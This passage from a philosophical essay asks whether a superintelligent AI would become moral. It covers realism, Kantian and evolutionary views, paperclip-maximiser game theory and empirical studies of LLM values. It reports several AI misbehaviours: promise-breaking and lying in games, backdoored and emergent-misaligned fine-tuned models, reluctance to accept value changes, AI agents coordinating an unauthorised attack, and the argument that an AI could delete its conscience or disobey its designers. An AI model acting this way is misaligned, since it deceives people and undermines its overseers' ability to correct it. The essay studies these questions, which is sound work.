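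In a later paper, Street tests this step with an imaginary Caligula, a character she borrows from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Unlike the real emperor, he is perfectly consistent. He wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the ordinary facts about his victims, makes no mistakes in logic, and still wants the same thing after years of careful reflection. Street thinks that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent values, so he has no reason to stop. In a comment on the blog exapologist (2013), a reader suggests that Street separates moral reasons from reasons overall. On this reading, people could still call his conduct immoral while admitting that he has no reason, overall, to change it.

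Many realists find this incredible. They say that his victims' suffering gives Caligula a very strong reason to stop, and that ignoring that reason is irrational however consistent he is. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except when they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit similarly thought that such a man would be irrational even if he made no mistake about the facts.

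Bostrom is willing to grant this, but he says the man could still be brilliant at planning, so he is not necessarily unintelligent. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if every fully rational agent would understand moral facts and act on them, an extremely intelligent agent might lack the ability needed to understand them. On this view, the realist may be right that Caligula is making a terrible mistake, but Caligula could still be very good at achieving his goals.

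A realist could answer that Caligula doesn't fully understand what pain is like, and that anyone who did would want to prevent it. This is possible, but it makes the moral fact much less like a theorem. A mathematician can follow a proof whatever she feels, but an AI that had never been in pain might be unable to learn this fact.

### The Kantian's reply

Kantians look for something that every agent is already committed to, so that no agent needs to discover a moral fact and then start caring about it. Christine Korsgaard gives one of the best-known arguments of this kind in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. When someone decides that it does, she treats her goal as worth pursuing. Korsgaard argues that the goal has this value only because a being who can set goals has chosen it, so she must also value her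 own ability to set goals. But other people have the same ability, and it would be arbitrary for her to value it only in herself.

If the argument works, it solves both problems. A merchant who cares about her salt is already committed to respecting the cloth merchant, and she can find this out by thinking about her own reasons. Korsgaard imagines someone tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" She thinks the tormentor can't simply carry on as before, because he has heard the question as a reason to stop.

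If Caligula were asked how he would like to be treated as he treats his victims, he might carry on anyway. He would probably reply that he wouldn't like it at all, and that this is why he takes care not to be the victim. He can admit that his victims have reasons to escape, and build higher walls because of it, but deny that their reasons are reasons for him. Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so nobody can have a reason that makes no claim on anyone else. Her critics reply that Caligula can understand everyone's reasons and act only on his own. He seems heartless, but it's hard to find a contradiction in what he does.

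The paperclip maximiser may value its own ability to set goals only as a tool for making paperclips. Korsgaard might say that something which never asks whether its goal is worth pursuing isn't an agent in the full sense. Enoch replies by asking why anyone should care about being an agent when they could be a "shmagent", something that plans and acts much as agents do but without the commitments that agency is supposed to bring. A shmagent could still plan well enough to outwit a merchant.

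Consistency does rule out some strange characters. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one version of Parfit's case in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having arranged a painful operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then working against each other. A demand for consistency gives such a man some reason to change, but it gives no such reason to Caligula or the maximiser, who want the same thing every day.

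### The same problems, the same rules

The evolutionary reply to Hume and Bostrom starts from the fact that rules about promises and theft help the people who follow them, while the pebble sorters' heaps are of no use to anyone. Any social species has to solve certain problems of cooperation, and only some rules solve them well, so intelligent social species will tend to settle on similar rules wherever they evolve. Sekatskaya compares this to sharks and dolphins, which separately evolved streamlined bodies that help them swim fast. She thinks any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out.

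Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser defend a related view in *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017), arguing that moral facts are largely facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it. True moral beliefs then help people deal with one another, so evolution would have favored accurate ones to some degree. This is also a reply to Street, since it explains why grasping moral truths would have been useful. Sterelny and Fraser claim only partial success, because moral thinking has several origins, many of them unrelated to truth. Their account also leaves a gap between knowing moral truths and caring about them, since a con man can use the same knowledge to find people who will trust him.

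Darwin's bees are a problem for the claim that every social species ends up with similar rules. Hive-bees are among the most social animals, yet their way of reproducing would give them duties that horrify us. In his 1985 essay *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*, the philosopher Michael Ruse took seriously the idea that intelligent extraterrestrials might evolve some rule of returning favours. But a year later he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote that it is easy to conceive of an intelligent species that considers cannibalism and the killing of parents highly moral.

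Even if other intelligent agents have moral rules similar to ours, those rules may protect only members of their own group, as rules against theft do in some human societies. A community of AIs might be scrupulously honest with one another and still steal from outsiders.

An AI might also not have these problems of cooperation. Bostrom thinks an intelligent alien that had evolved in a social species could well be loyal to its group, resent free riders and care about its reputation. He says an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Advanced software agents could make exact copies of themselves and swap memories, so a population of them might not resemble a society of separate persons.

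Copying an agent can remove the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both merchants are copies of the same paperclip maximiser, and the payoffs in their game are paperclips. Neither cares which of them has the paperclips, only how many there are. The total is 6 if both deliver, 5 if only one does, and 4 if neither does. Delivering adds one paperclip whatever the other copy does, so both deliver without needing guilt, trust or a court.

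The copies would still need some conventions, such as which of them fetches the wire and which bends it, though an agent that could do everything alone would not need even these. But the copies would have no use for most of the behaviours on Curry and colleagues' list. They would have nothing to fight over, so they would not need to respect one another's property or show courage to settle a contest. This changes if each copy wants only the paperclips it makes itself, because the copies would then be rivals.

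The evolutionary reply works better in a world of many AIs that have different goals, are about equally strong and need one another's help. They would face the merchants' problem in full and might well settle on rules about promises and property that people would recognise. But they might follow those rules only because doing so served their goals. Our ancestors couldn't calculate what a good reputation would be worth over forty years, so feelings such as guilt largely took the place of that calculation. An agent that can make the calculation has less need of those feelings.

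### Would an AI delete its conscience?

An AI might also acquire something like a human conscience from human writing or deliberate training. Sekatskaya asks whether the AI would keep it. People can't easily rewire their brains, but an AI that controlled the computers it ran on could rewrite itself, so it would keep its conscience only as long as it chose to. If its conscience were all that stopped it from seizing power, deleting it might seem sensible to the AI.

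Sekatskaya answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill". People who take the pill stop caring about babies and may start to enjoy killing them. It has no other effects, and someone offers a reward for taking it. Sekatskaya thinks people with a moral sense would refuse, because they care about babies now and don't want to become a danger to them. An AI that really cared about people could refuse to delete its conscience for the same reason.

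Bostrom uses much the same reasoning to argue that an agent will protect its final goals. It applies just as well to the paperclip maximiser, which would refuse a pill that gave it a conscience. So the thought experiment gives some hope only if an AI already cares about people.

Whether an agent would refuse the pill also depends on what its conscience is like. A merchant who delivers because she would feel guilty about cheating a fair dealer might mind the guilt itself or her partner's loss. If she minds only the guilt, she should take the pill, which would let her cheat and enjoy the full 5. If she minds her partner's loss, the pill is no use to her, because her partner would still lose the cloth. Without the pill, both kinds of merchant deliver, so an outside observer couldn't tell them apart. Most people probably mind both to some degree. Some cross the street to avoid a beggar, for example,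 which spares their feelings but doesn't help the beggar.

Sekatskaya's condition is that the AI identify wholeheartedly with its values, as the second merchant does. She argues that this can't happen if developers impose the values by threatening to alter or delete the AI, because it will then treat them as outside constraints and look for a way round them. She thinks the AI needs freedom to develop its own character and legal rights that protect it from interference. But children don't choose the values they grow up with, and their parents do sometimes threaten them, yet many come to hold those values sincerely. Sekatskaya could reply that parents don't threaten to erase their children, and that most children can expect to become free adults. That is a fair reply, but the example of children still suggests that values imposed from outside can sometimes become an agent's own.

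Dale and Saad point out that AIs could also change their values in response to an argument like Street's, even if the argument is mistaken. An AI might decide that its concern for people is a leftover from human evolution and stop taking it seriously. But Street's own view doesn't require this. A mother who learns that evolution explains her love for her child doesn't usually love the child less. The danger is greater for an AI that cares about people only because it believes an independent moral truth requires it to.

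### What each view predicts

Philosophers who disagree about the nature of morality should expect different things from the paperclip maximiser. Some realists think anyone who fully understands a moral fact will feel moved to act on it, while others think a person can understand it and not care. Street defends a kind of constructivism, on which what an agent has reason to do depends on what it values.

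| View | Would it learn that cheating is wrong? | Would that make it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, where moral knowledge always motivates | Perhaps, if it has the ability to grasp moral facts | Yes, unless its wish for paperclips is stronger |
| Realism, where moral knowledge may not motivate | Perhaps, for the same reason | Only if it also cares about doing right |
| Korsgaard's Kantian view | Yes, if it asks what makes its own goal worth pursuing | Yes, if it is consistent |
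| Evolutionary convergence | It would learn which rules support cooperation | Only while it needs partners who would punish cheating |
| Street's constructivism | It would learn that people value honesty | No, unless honesty produced more paperclips |

Realists and Kantians could therefore be right about morality even if some maximisers never change. A maximiser might be unable to grasp moral facts, or might never ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. Either view gives some hope that a very intelligent agent would turn out moral, but neither is a good reason to hand over the salt.

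An AI that discovered the true morality would not necessarily be on our side. It might keep every promise and also decide that people treat animals abominably. Sekatskaya says that it would have a duty to disobey its designers if their values conflicted with the moral truth.

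## How much human morality today's AI systems have learned

Unlike the paperclip maximiser, today's AI systems have something a little like a human past that could have given them a conscience. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a program that learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing. That writing is full of promises, apologies and quarrels about who cheated whom, so a program that predicts it well has to learn a lot about what people approve of and what makes them angry.

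Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, a step called fine-tuning. They often ask people to compare its answers, then adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. Some developers also write down the norms they want it to follow.

Today's AI systems learn from people who have moral intuitions, which is relevant to the premise that an advanced AI may lack them. But a model could know what people call cheating and still change its verdict whenever someone rewords the question. It could also give the same sound verdict every time and still cheat when it acts.

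### A constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published Claude's constitution, a document it uses in training. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement. Anthropic allows Claude to reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, but wants its conduct to keep very firmly to basic norms that most people accept, such as opposing murder, torture and lying, and supporting fairness, helping others and keeping commitments. Claude should distrust any reasoning whose conclusion seriously conflicts with these norms, however convincing it seems.

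This is a cautious answer to Sekatskaya's point that an AI that discovered the true morality would have a duty to disobey its designers. It also relies on people's agreement about which things matter, since people agree more about that than about how to weigh them. Anthropic asks Claude to be more honest than common morality requires, since most people forgive white lies and Claude is not supposed to tell any.

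In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise the general practice of giving AI systems their values as text. They say such text doesn't commit anyone to an account of what values are or how they fit together, so developers have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations. One of their examples is an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. A defender of the practice can answer that human norms are vague too, and that people manage because they have the judgement to apply them. Anthropic's approach assumes that Claude has learned enough of that judgement.

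### What the models know

One way to test a model's moral knowledge is to give it the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when a crash is unavoidable. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* applies this test to 52 models. The larger models' judgements were fairly close to people's, and tended to favour saving people over animals and more lives over fewer. Newer versions of a model were not always closer to human judgements than older ones.

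The match is weaker when the comparison covers more languages. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that every model it tested departed from human preferences, sometimes very strongly, and that the same model judged differently in different languages. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari and colleagues, compared a GPT model's answers to an international survey of values with those of people in many countries. The model's answers were most like those of people in Western, educated and rich societies, and the resemblance fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States grew (a correlation of −0.70).

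*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used Haidt's theory of moral foundations to compare many models with a nationally representative sample of people. The models differed from the sample and from one another in how much they relied on each foundation, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. A model can therefore agree with nearly everyone that fairness and loyalty matter and still weigh them in a way that few people would.

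The results of all such comparisons depend on how researchers ask the questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that some models gave different verdicts when the labels on two options were changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They reject earlier claims about how well models' moral judgements match people's. Their objection applies most directly to studies that ask a model to choose between two labelled scenarios, as Moral Machine studies usually do.

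Some evidence comes from a model's internal workings rather than its answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple mathematical test could identify which moral foundation a text involved from a model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This suggests that models can learn moral categories from ordinary text without any lessons in ethics. But a model's ability to recognize what people count as a betrayal doesn't show that it would keep a promise.

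### Yes, no and the roommate

A language model's moral judgements can be inconsistent. In an example from the news site 404 Media, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. When asked "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", models often answer "no" to both, which is a contradiction.

The first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people chosen to represent the United States. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, such as having to save water in a drought, and the models' answers to these were more altruistic than people's. In the other 13, which included whistle-blowing and assisted suicide, the models' answers favored inaction more strongly than people's did. Psychologists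 call this preference omission bias, and most people have it to some degree.

A second study, with 474 people, found a bias toward answering "no" in most of the models but not in the people. Both biases also appeared in a third study, which used everyday quarrels from the online forum Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues then looked for the cause by comparing three versions of one model, Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong biases of both kinds, while the version trained only to predict text and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. The biases therefore seem to have come from the training meant to make the model behave well, and probably not from the human writing it learned from. The models' unusual altruism may have the same source.

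The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. A model with a settled view should approve of an action exactly when it does not oppose it. Huang measured departures from this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, scored −0.91. Most of this (−0.70) was a bias towards the word "no", and the rest (−0.21) was a bias towards whichever answer appeared last.

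GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly free of bias on the same measure, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and varied everything else, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it. The usual check, which only reverses the question, would have missed this.

Huang also found that the models' judgements were more stable when they rated each course of action on a number scale. Their ratings stayed fairly steady across scales and wordings. When the models stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results mostly agreed with the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). The models therefore do seem to have moral views, but yes-or-no questions measure them badly. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers, but less so for anyone who lets a model approve or reject actions with a single word.

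### Preferences that nobody chose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's choices fit together into something like a system of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models again and again which of two they preferred. They then gave each event an average value μ and a spread σ, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. On this account, the chance that a model prefers event *x* to event *y* is

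Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*)/√(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ is the standard formula for the area under a bell curve. For example, if *x* has an average value 1 higher than *y* and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

These formulas predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also rarely preferred one event to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. For the largest models, the chance of such a cycle was below 1 per cent.

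The preferences themselves were less reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another. They fitted a curve, *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the value the model placed on *N* lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same value as a given number in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Presumably no developer wanted these preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues say that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

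More encouragingly, Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more averse to gaining power by force. Larger models had more similar preferences too, and the researchers think this may be because the models learn from much the same text. This seems to conflict with Kirgis's finding that more capable models differ more, though the two studies asked very different questions. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed later, which is encouraging only if those values are good.

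It is unclear whether these exchange rates reflect the model's values or the way the question is posed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models across different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Broad priorities stayed similar across tasks, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of countries changed between tasks most often, and the smallest model's changed least often.

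People also behave differently in different settings, as the players in Henrich's ultimatum games seem to have done. A model that values things differently in a school essay and a Reddit post may be copying this human habit, but the inconsistency still makes it hard to make a deal with.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that nobody can trust an agent or cooperate with it effectively if they can't tell from its choice in one case what it will do in a similar one. For example, a model that prefers a treatment for blindness to a new public library should also prefer a version of the treatment that restores more of the patients' sight. They built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the one before in a single respect, and compared every statement with 30 others. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse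 one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason improved coherence more than size did, and the largest of the three models was not the most coherent. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. It is also lenient, because a model that always chose the treatment over the library would pass without distinguishing between the versions. Even so, GPT-5.4 with reasoning failed about two comparisons in five, which is more than a model with a settled system of values should fail.

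### How models play

The experiments so far test what models say they would choose. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), models played games for points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. Each pair played ten rounds and was told the number in advance.

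In an experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after that. Defecting earned GPT-4 10 points a round because the partner kept cooperating, though it also looks like a grudge, or the grim strategy that keeps two merchants honest. When they told GPT-4 in advance what the partner would do, it defected from the start. But when they mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection, as people tend to do.

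In another game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Going together is worth 10 points to the one who gets their choice and 7 to the other, and going separately is worth nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played against a partner programmed to take turns, it chose its own preference, football, every time, so the two met in only half of the rounds. Self-interest does not explain this, because GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round and would have averaged 8.5 by taking turns.

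When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 did so correctly from the fifth round on. It had learned the convention but did not tend to follow it, and it lost points as a result. It coordinated better when it had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

Models now differ widely in how often they cooperate in games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes 25 models that played 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes cooperated even after its partner had defected. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated up to the ninth round and defected in the tenth, when its partner could no longer punish it.

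The company that made a model was a good predictor of how much the model cooperated. All these companies train their models on large amounts of human writing, so the writing alone can't explain the differences, which probably come largely from what each company did afterwards. The prisoner's dilemma is also one of the most discussed examples in social science, so a model may just be repeating one of the many opinions in its training data about how to play.

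Promises are a closer match to the merchants' problem. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises when it serves their own interest. They also told lies that left both themselves and the group worse off, at average rates across six games ranging from 3 per cent for GPT-5 to 14 per cent for DeepSeek-v3.2. A self-interested agent that reasoned well would not tell such lies, so some of the dishonesty looks more like confusion than selfishness.

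Models may also cooperate more readily with models like themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate, mostly in versions of the prisoner's dilemma. This cooperation need not extend to people. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI coordinated with one another in an unauthorised attack on another company's systems.

### People who exploit machines

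People's moral intuitions don't fully extend to machines either. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews experiments on the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. In some of the experiments, people were more willing to exploit a machine than a human and felt less guilt about it.

In the study with the clearest design, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a human or a bot and told them, truly or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people were told they were playing a bot. Although the bots were no less cooperative than before, people no longer felt they owed them anything, which is a difference in whom a moral rule covers.

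Machines can also make it easier for people to cheat each other. Yasseri and colleagues point to research in which people gave tasks to an AI that followed dishonest instructions a human helper might have refused. An employee can protect people outside her company by refusing an order she thinks is wrong, but a model protects them only if it has learned to refuse and keeps refusing when a user insists.

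Other experiments suggest that rewards and punishments can reduce people's bias against partners they believe to be machines. The bias may not be permanent, but an AI can't count on people's goodwill just because it behaves well.

### Bad code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), accidentally found that a model's good conduct can change quickly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the user was not told about. There was nothing about ethics, politics or AI in this training. When they then asked the model a set of open questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original model almost never answered like this.

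In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but the user had asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. That copy did not become hostile. Because the code was identical, the difference must have come from whether writing it meant deceiving someone.

In another version, they trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Its hostility appeared mostly when that phrase was present. Anyone who tested the model without the phrase would have thought it was safe.

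The experiment suggests that the model had learned something real about morality. Nobody had taught it that a programmer who secretly sabotages a client's software might also wish people harm. It seems to have picked up that association from human writing, along with the idea that the same act is innocent when the client has asked for it. Its morality may still have been shallow, since a few thousand examples of bad code were enough to undo a good part of it.

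### Inheritance or imitation

These results could mean that models inherit much of the common ground that helps people cooperate. On this reading, they learn which acts people condemn and how motives matter, and this knowledge shapes what they do. The results could also mean that models imitate the way people express morality but lack the motives that normally go with it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites earlier findings of "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral arguments to the apparent identity of the person asking, and "moral hypocrisy", a gap between a model's general principles and its verdicts on particular cases.

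The evidence that models have inherited human morality is strongest for moral knowledge. Huang's steady ratings and the contrast between the two sets of flawed code would be hard to explain if models had only memorised phrases. Imitation better explains other results, such as GPT-4's failure to follow a convention it could predict and how easily models break promises. Both explanations could be partly right, because a model could inherit people's moral categories but only imitate their commitment to them.

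It is fair to ask whether an AI system has motives even though it might not feel anything, because a motive here need not be a feeling. Railton thinks an artificial agent could hold itself to an agreement without guilt. The salt merchant cares whether something in the model keeps it honest when cheating would serve its other aims, regardless of who is watching or how she words the deal.

Researchers could test whether a model has learned honesty or only imitates it by presenting the same temptation in many unfamiliar forms, without the well-known games or moral vocabulary that might remind the model of what a decent person would say. If the model behaves honestly only when the situation looks like a test of honesty, it is probably imitating. Researchers would have to hide the purpose of the test well, because a model that recognises a test can behave well only because it is being tested.

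They could also check which changes to a question affect a model's answer. A merchant with a conscience cares whether her partner lost the salt in a flood or stole it, but her judgment doesn't change if the two possibilities are labeled "1" and "2" instead of "A" and "B". Models that inherited human morality should respond the same way. So far, models have responded to intentions in some experiments, but in far too many their answers have changed with the labels.

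Researchers might learn more by looking inside the model. They can already detect moral categories in its activations, but a model might use these only to predict what people will say. To test this, researchers could weaken the model's internal signal that an act is wrong, leave its other abilities intact, and see whether it cheats more. If it does, the signal helped keep it honest. If it still describes cheating as wrong and cheats no more than before, its honesty has some other source.

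Finally, researchers could reward a model for cheating in one narrow task and measure how honest it remains in others. Betley and colleagues' results are a bad sign, though people placed in corrupt organisations sometimes change too, and nobody has run the same experiment on people. A fair comparison would also include models that had practised keeping their word under pressure. If those models stayed honest in other tasks after being rewarded for cheating, it would be much harder to call their honesty an imitation.

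## What is left for cooperation with a paperclip maximiser

An AI that only imitated honesty would be much like the paperclip maximiser, which knows what people call cheating and doesn't care. One way to see what such an agent might still have reason to do is to start from a case where nothing pushes either side towards cooperation, then add conditions that favour it one at a time. Yudkowsky described such a case in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008).

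### Lives against paperclips

Four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. They can produce it only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which wants the substance to make paperclips. At the end, each side has one chance to seize extra for itself, but seizing destroys some of the substance. The two sides have never met and will never meet again. The maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so people can't influence it by offering to make paperclips in ours or threatening to destroy them.

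| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| People cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| People defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Yudkowsky thinks the usual story about two prisoners doesn't show people a real prisoner's dilemma. In his version, a prisoner who testifies takes a year off his own sentence and adds two to his partner's. Readers are supposed to pretend they don't care about the partner, but Yudkowsky thinks they can't, just as jurors can't ignore how a decision turned out when they judge it. Most readers would feel bad about going free while the partner spent three years in prison, so they look for a way to get both prisoners to stay silent. Their sympathy turns the dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where the only worry is whether the other prisoner feels the same.

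A reader who teaches game theory objected that a payoff table already counts any concern for the other player. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought students would not understand this until they saw a case where the numbers actually described what they wanted.

The paperclip version is meant to be that case. Whatever the maximiser does, people save a billion more lives by defecting, and this costs the maximiser two paperclips. Sympathy would lead a person to cooperate only if she thought a paperclip was worth more than half a billion lives. Guilt is not much help either, because Yudkowsky's maximiser feels no pain when it loses paperclips and no betrayal when somebody cheats it. A decent person may therefore think defecting is right, not just tempting. But mutual defection saves a billion fewer lives than mutual cooperation. When a reader agreed that people should defect, Yudkowsky replied that he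 hadn't said he would defect.

### What the maximiser lacks and what it keeps

The maximiser lacks sympathy, guilt, resentment and a sense of fairness. Without sympathy or guilt, it will take the third paperclip whenever it safely can. It has no opinion on whether an even split is fair, but it can learn that people expect one, just as a Machiguenga visitor could learn which offers the Hadza refuse.

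A paperclip maximiser feels no resentment, so it won't punish cheats out of anger. People can therefore cheat it safely unless punishing them would bring it more paperclips later. But it also won't take revenge on generous people, as some students in Muscat and Athens seem to have done, or treat an offer of money as an insult. It holds nothing sacred, including paperclips, so it would let someone melt down a million of them in return for a million and one.

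A paperclip maximiser still has foresight and an interest in any deal that yields more paperclips. It can remember what people did last time, predict what they will do next, and wait a century for a better return.

### Meeting again

If the two sides expect to meet again, a side that cheats loses later trade. With these payoffs, the chance of another meeting must be at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half, to deter cheating, which is lower than the two thirds the merchants needed.

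This condition assumes that the stakes stay the same. Suppose the chance of another meeting is always nine in ten, so each side expects nine more meetings. If the maximiser cheats, it gains 1 paperclip today but loses 9 later, on average. If one day's production is ten times the usual amount, it gains 10 by cheating, so it will cheat that day. A merchant with a strong conscience might still deal honestly.

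Cooperation can also fail when both sides know which round is the last. Yudkowsky's sequel, *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), has the two sides play exactly 100 rounds. If both reason backwards from the last round, they defect every time, and humans save 100 million lives instead of the 200 million they would have saved if both sides had always cooperated.

Several readers replied that a little doubt changes this. Suppose people play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the maximiser's previous move. If the maximiser always defects, they save a million fewer lives than they would by always defecting. If it also plays tit for tat, they save 98 million more. Tit for tat is therefore worth trying if the chance that the maximiser will respond in kind is more than one in 99. But a clever maximiser would plan to stop cooperating just before the end, and people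 would plan to stop just before that. Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if both players were superintelligences and neither saw a realistic chance that the other was stupid. There would then be very little of the doubt that could justify trying tit for tat.

### Contracts and hostages

An enforceable contract could remove the temptation to cheat even in a single meeting. The maximiser always gains exactly one paperclip by defecting, so it would cooperate if it had left two with a trustee who would return them only if it cooperated. People would also have to deposit something worth more to them than a billion lives. It's hard to think of anyone who could hold these deposits, because a human trustee would have a very strong reason to favour humans and no court has power over both dimensions.

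One reader suggested that, instead of using a trustee, each side put a bomb on its own share of the substance and give the other side the detonator. If the maximiser took more than its share, people would blow that share up.

People have little reason to fear that the maximiser will use its detonator. Once they have cheated it, blowing up their share would bring it no paperclips, and it isn't angry. The human threat is easier to believe, because angry people do punish cheats even at a loss to themselves. The maximiser's lack of resentment therefore puts it at a disadvantage. It could solve this problem with a bomb that goes off automatically when anyone seizes extra, as long as people could inspect it.

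A contract also works only to the extent that someone can check whether the parties are keeping it. Honest partners often follow the spirit of an agreement where its wording has gaps, but a maximiser would look for gaps to exploit.

### Reading each other's programs

The two sides might not need a contract if each could see what the other was going to do. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they choose. A simple program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would cooperate even if they met only once, and nobody could cheat either of them. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a tiny irrelevant change to one copy, such as an added comment, would make the other defect. This method would not work between people and a maximiser, because they could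 not match exactly.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that can cooperate with programs unlike itself. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as its proof system never proves anything false, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

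Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that each would wait for the other forever. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" for some statement *P*, it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. The system can verify this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*, and both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

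Neither program needs to know or care what the other wants. One could be playing for lives and the other for paperclips.

A maximiser would probably prefer a variant called PrudentBot, which also checks that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against any program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against such programs with the example of a cold virus. In a sense, the virus cooperates by not mutating to make its host much sicker, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. People who cooperated with everyone on principle would be in the virus's position, and would save no lives against a maximiser that played like PrudentBot.

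Cooperation doesn't require certainty about what the other side will do. Suppose people predict the maximiser's choice correctly with probability *q*, and cooperate only when they expect it to cooperate. The maximiser then gets 2*q* paperclips on average by cooperating and *q* + 3(1 − *q*) by defecting, so it should cooperate if *q* is above three quarters. People would have to be about as predictable, since they are tempted to defect too.

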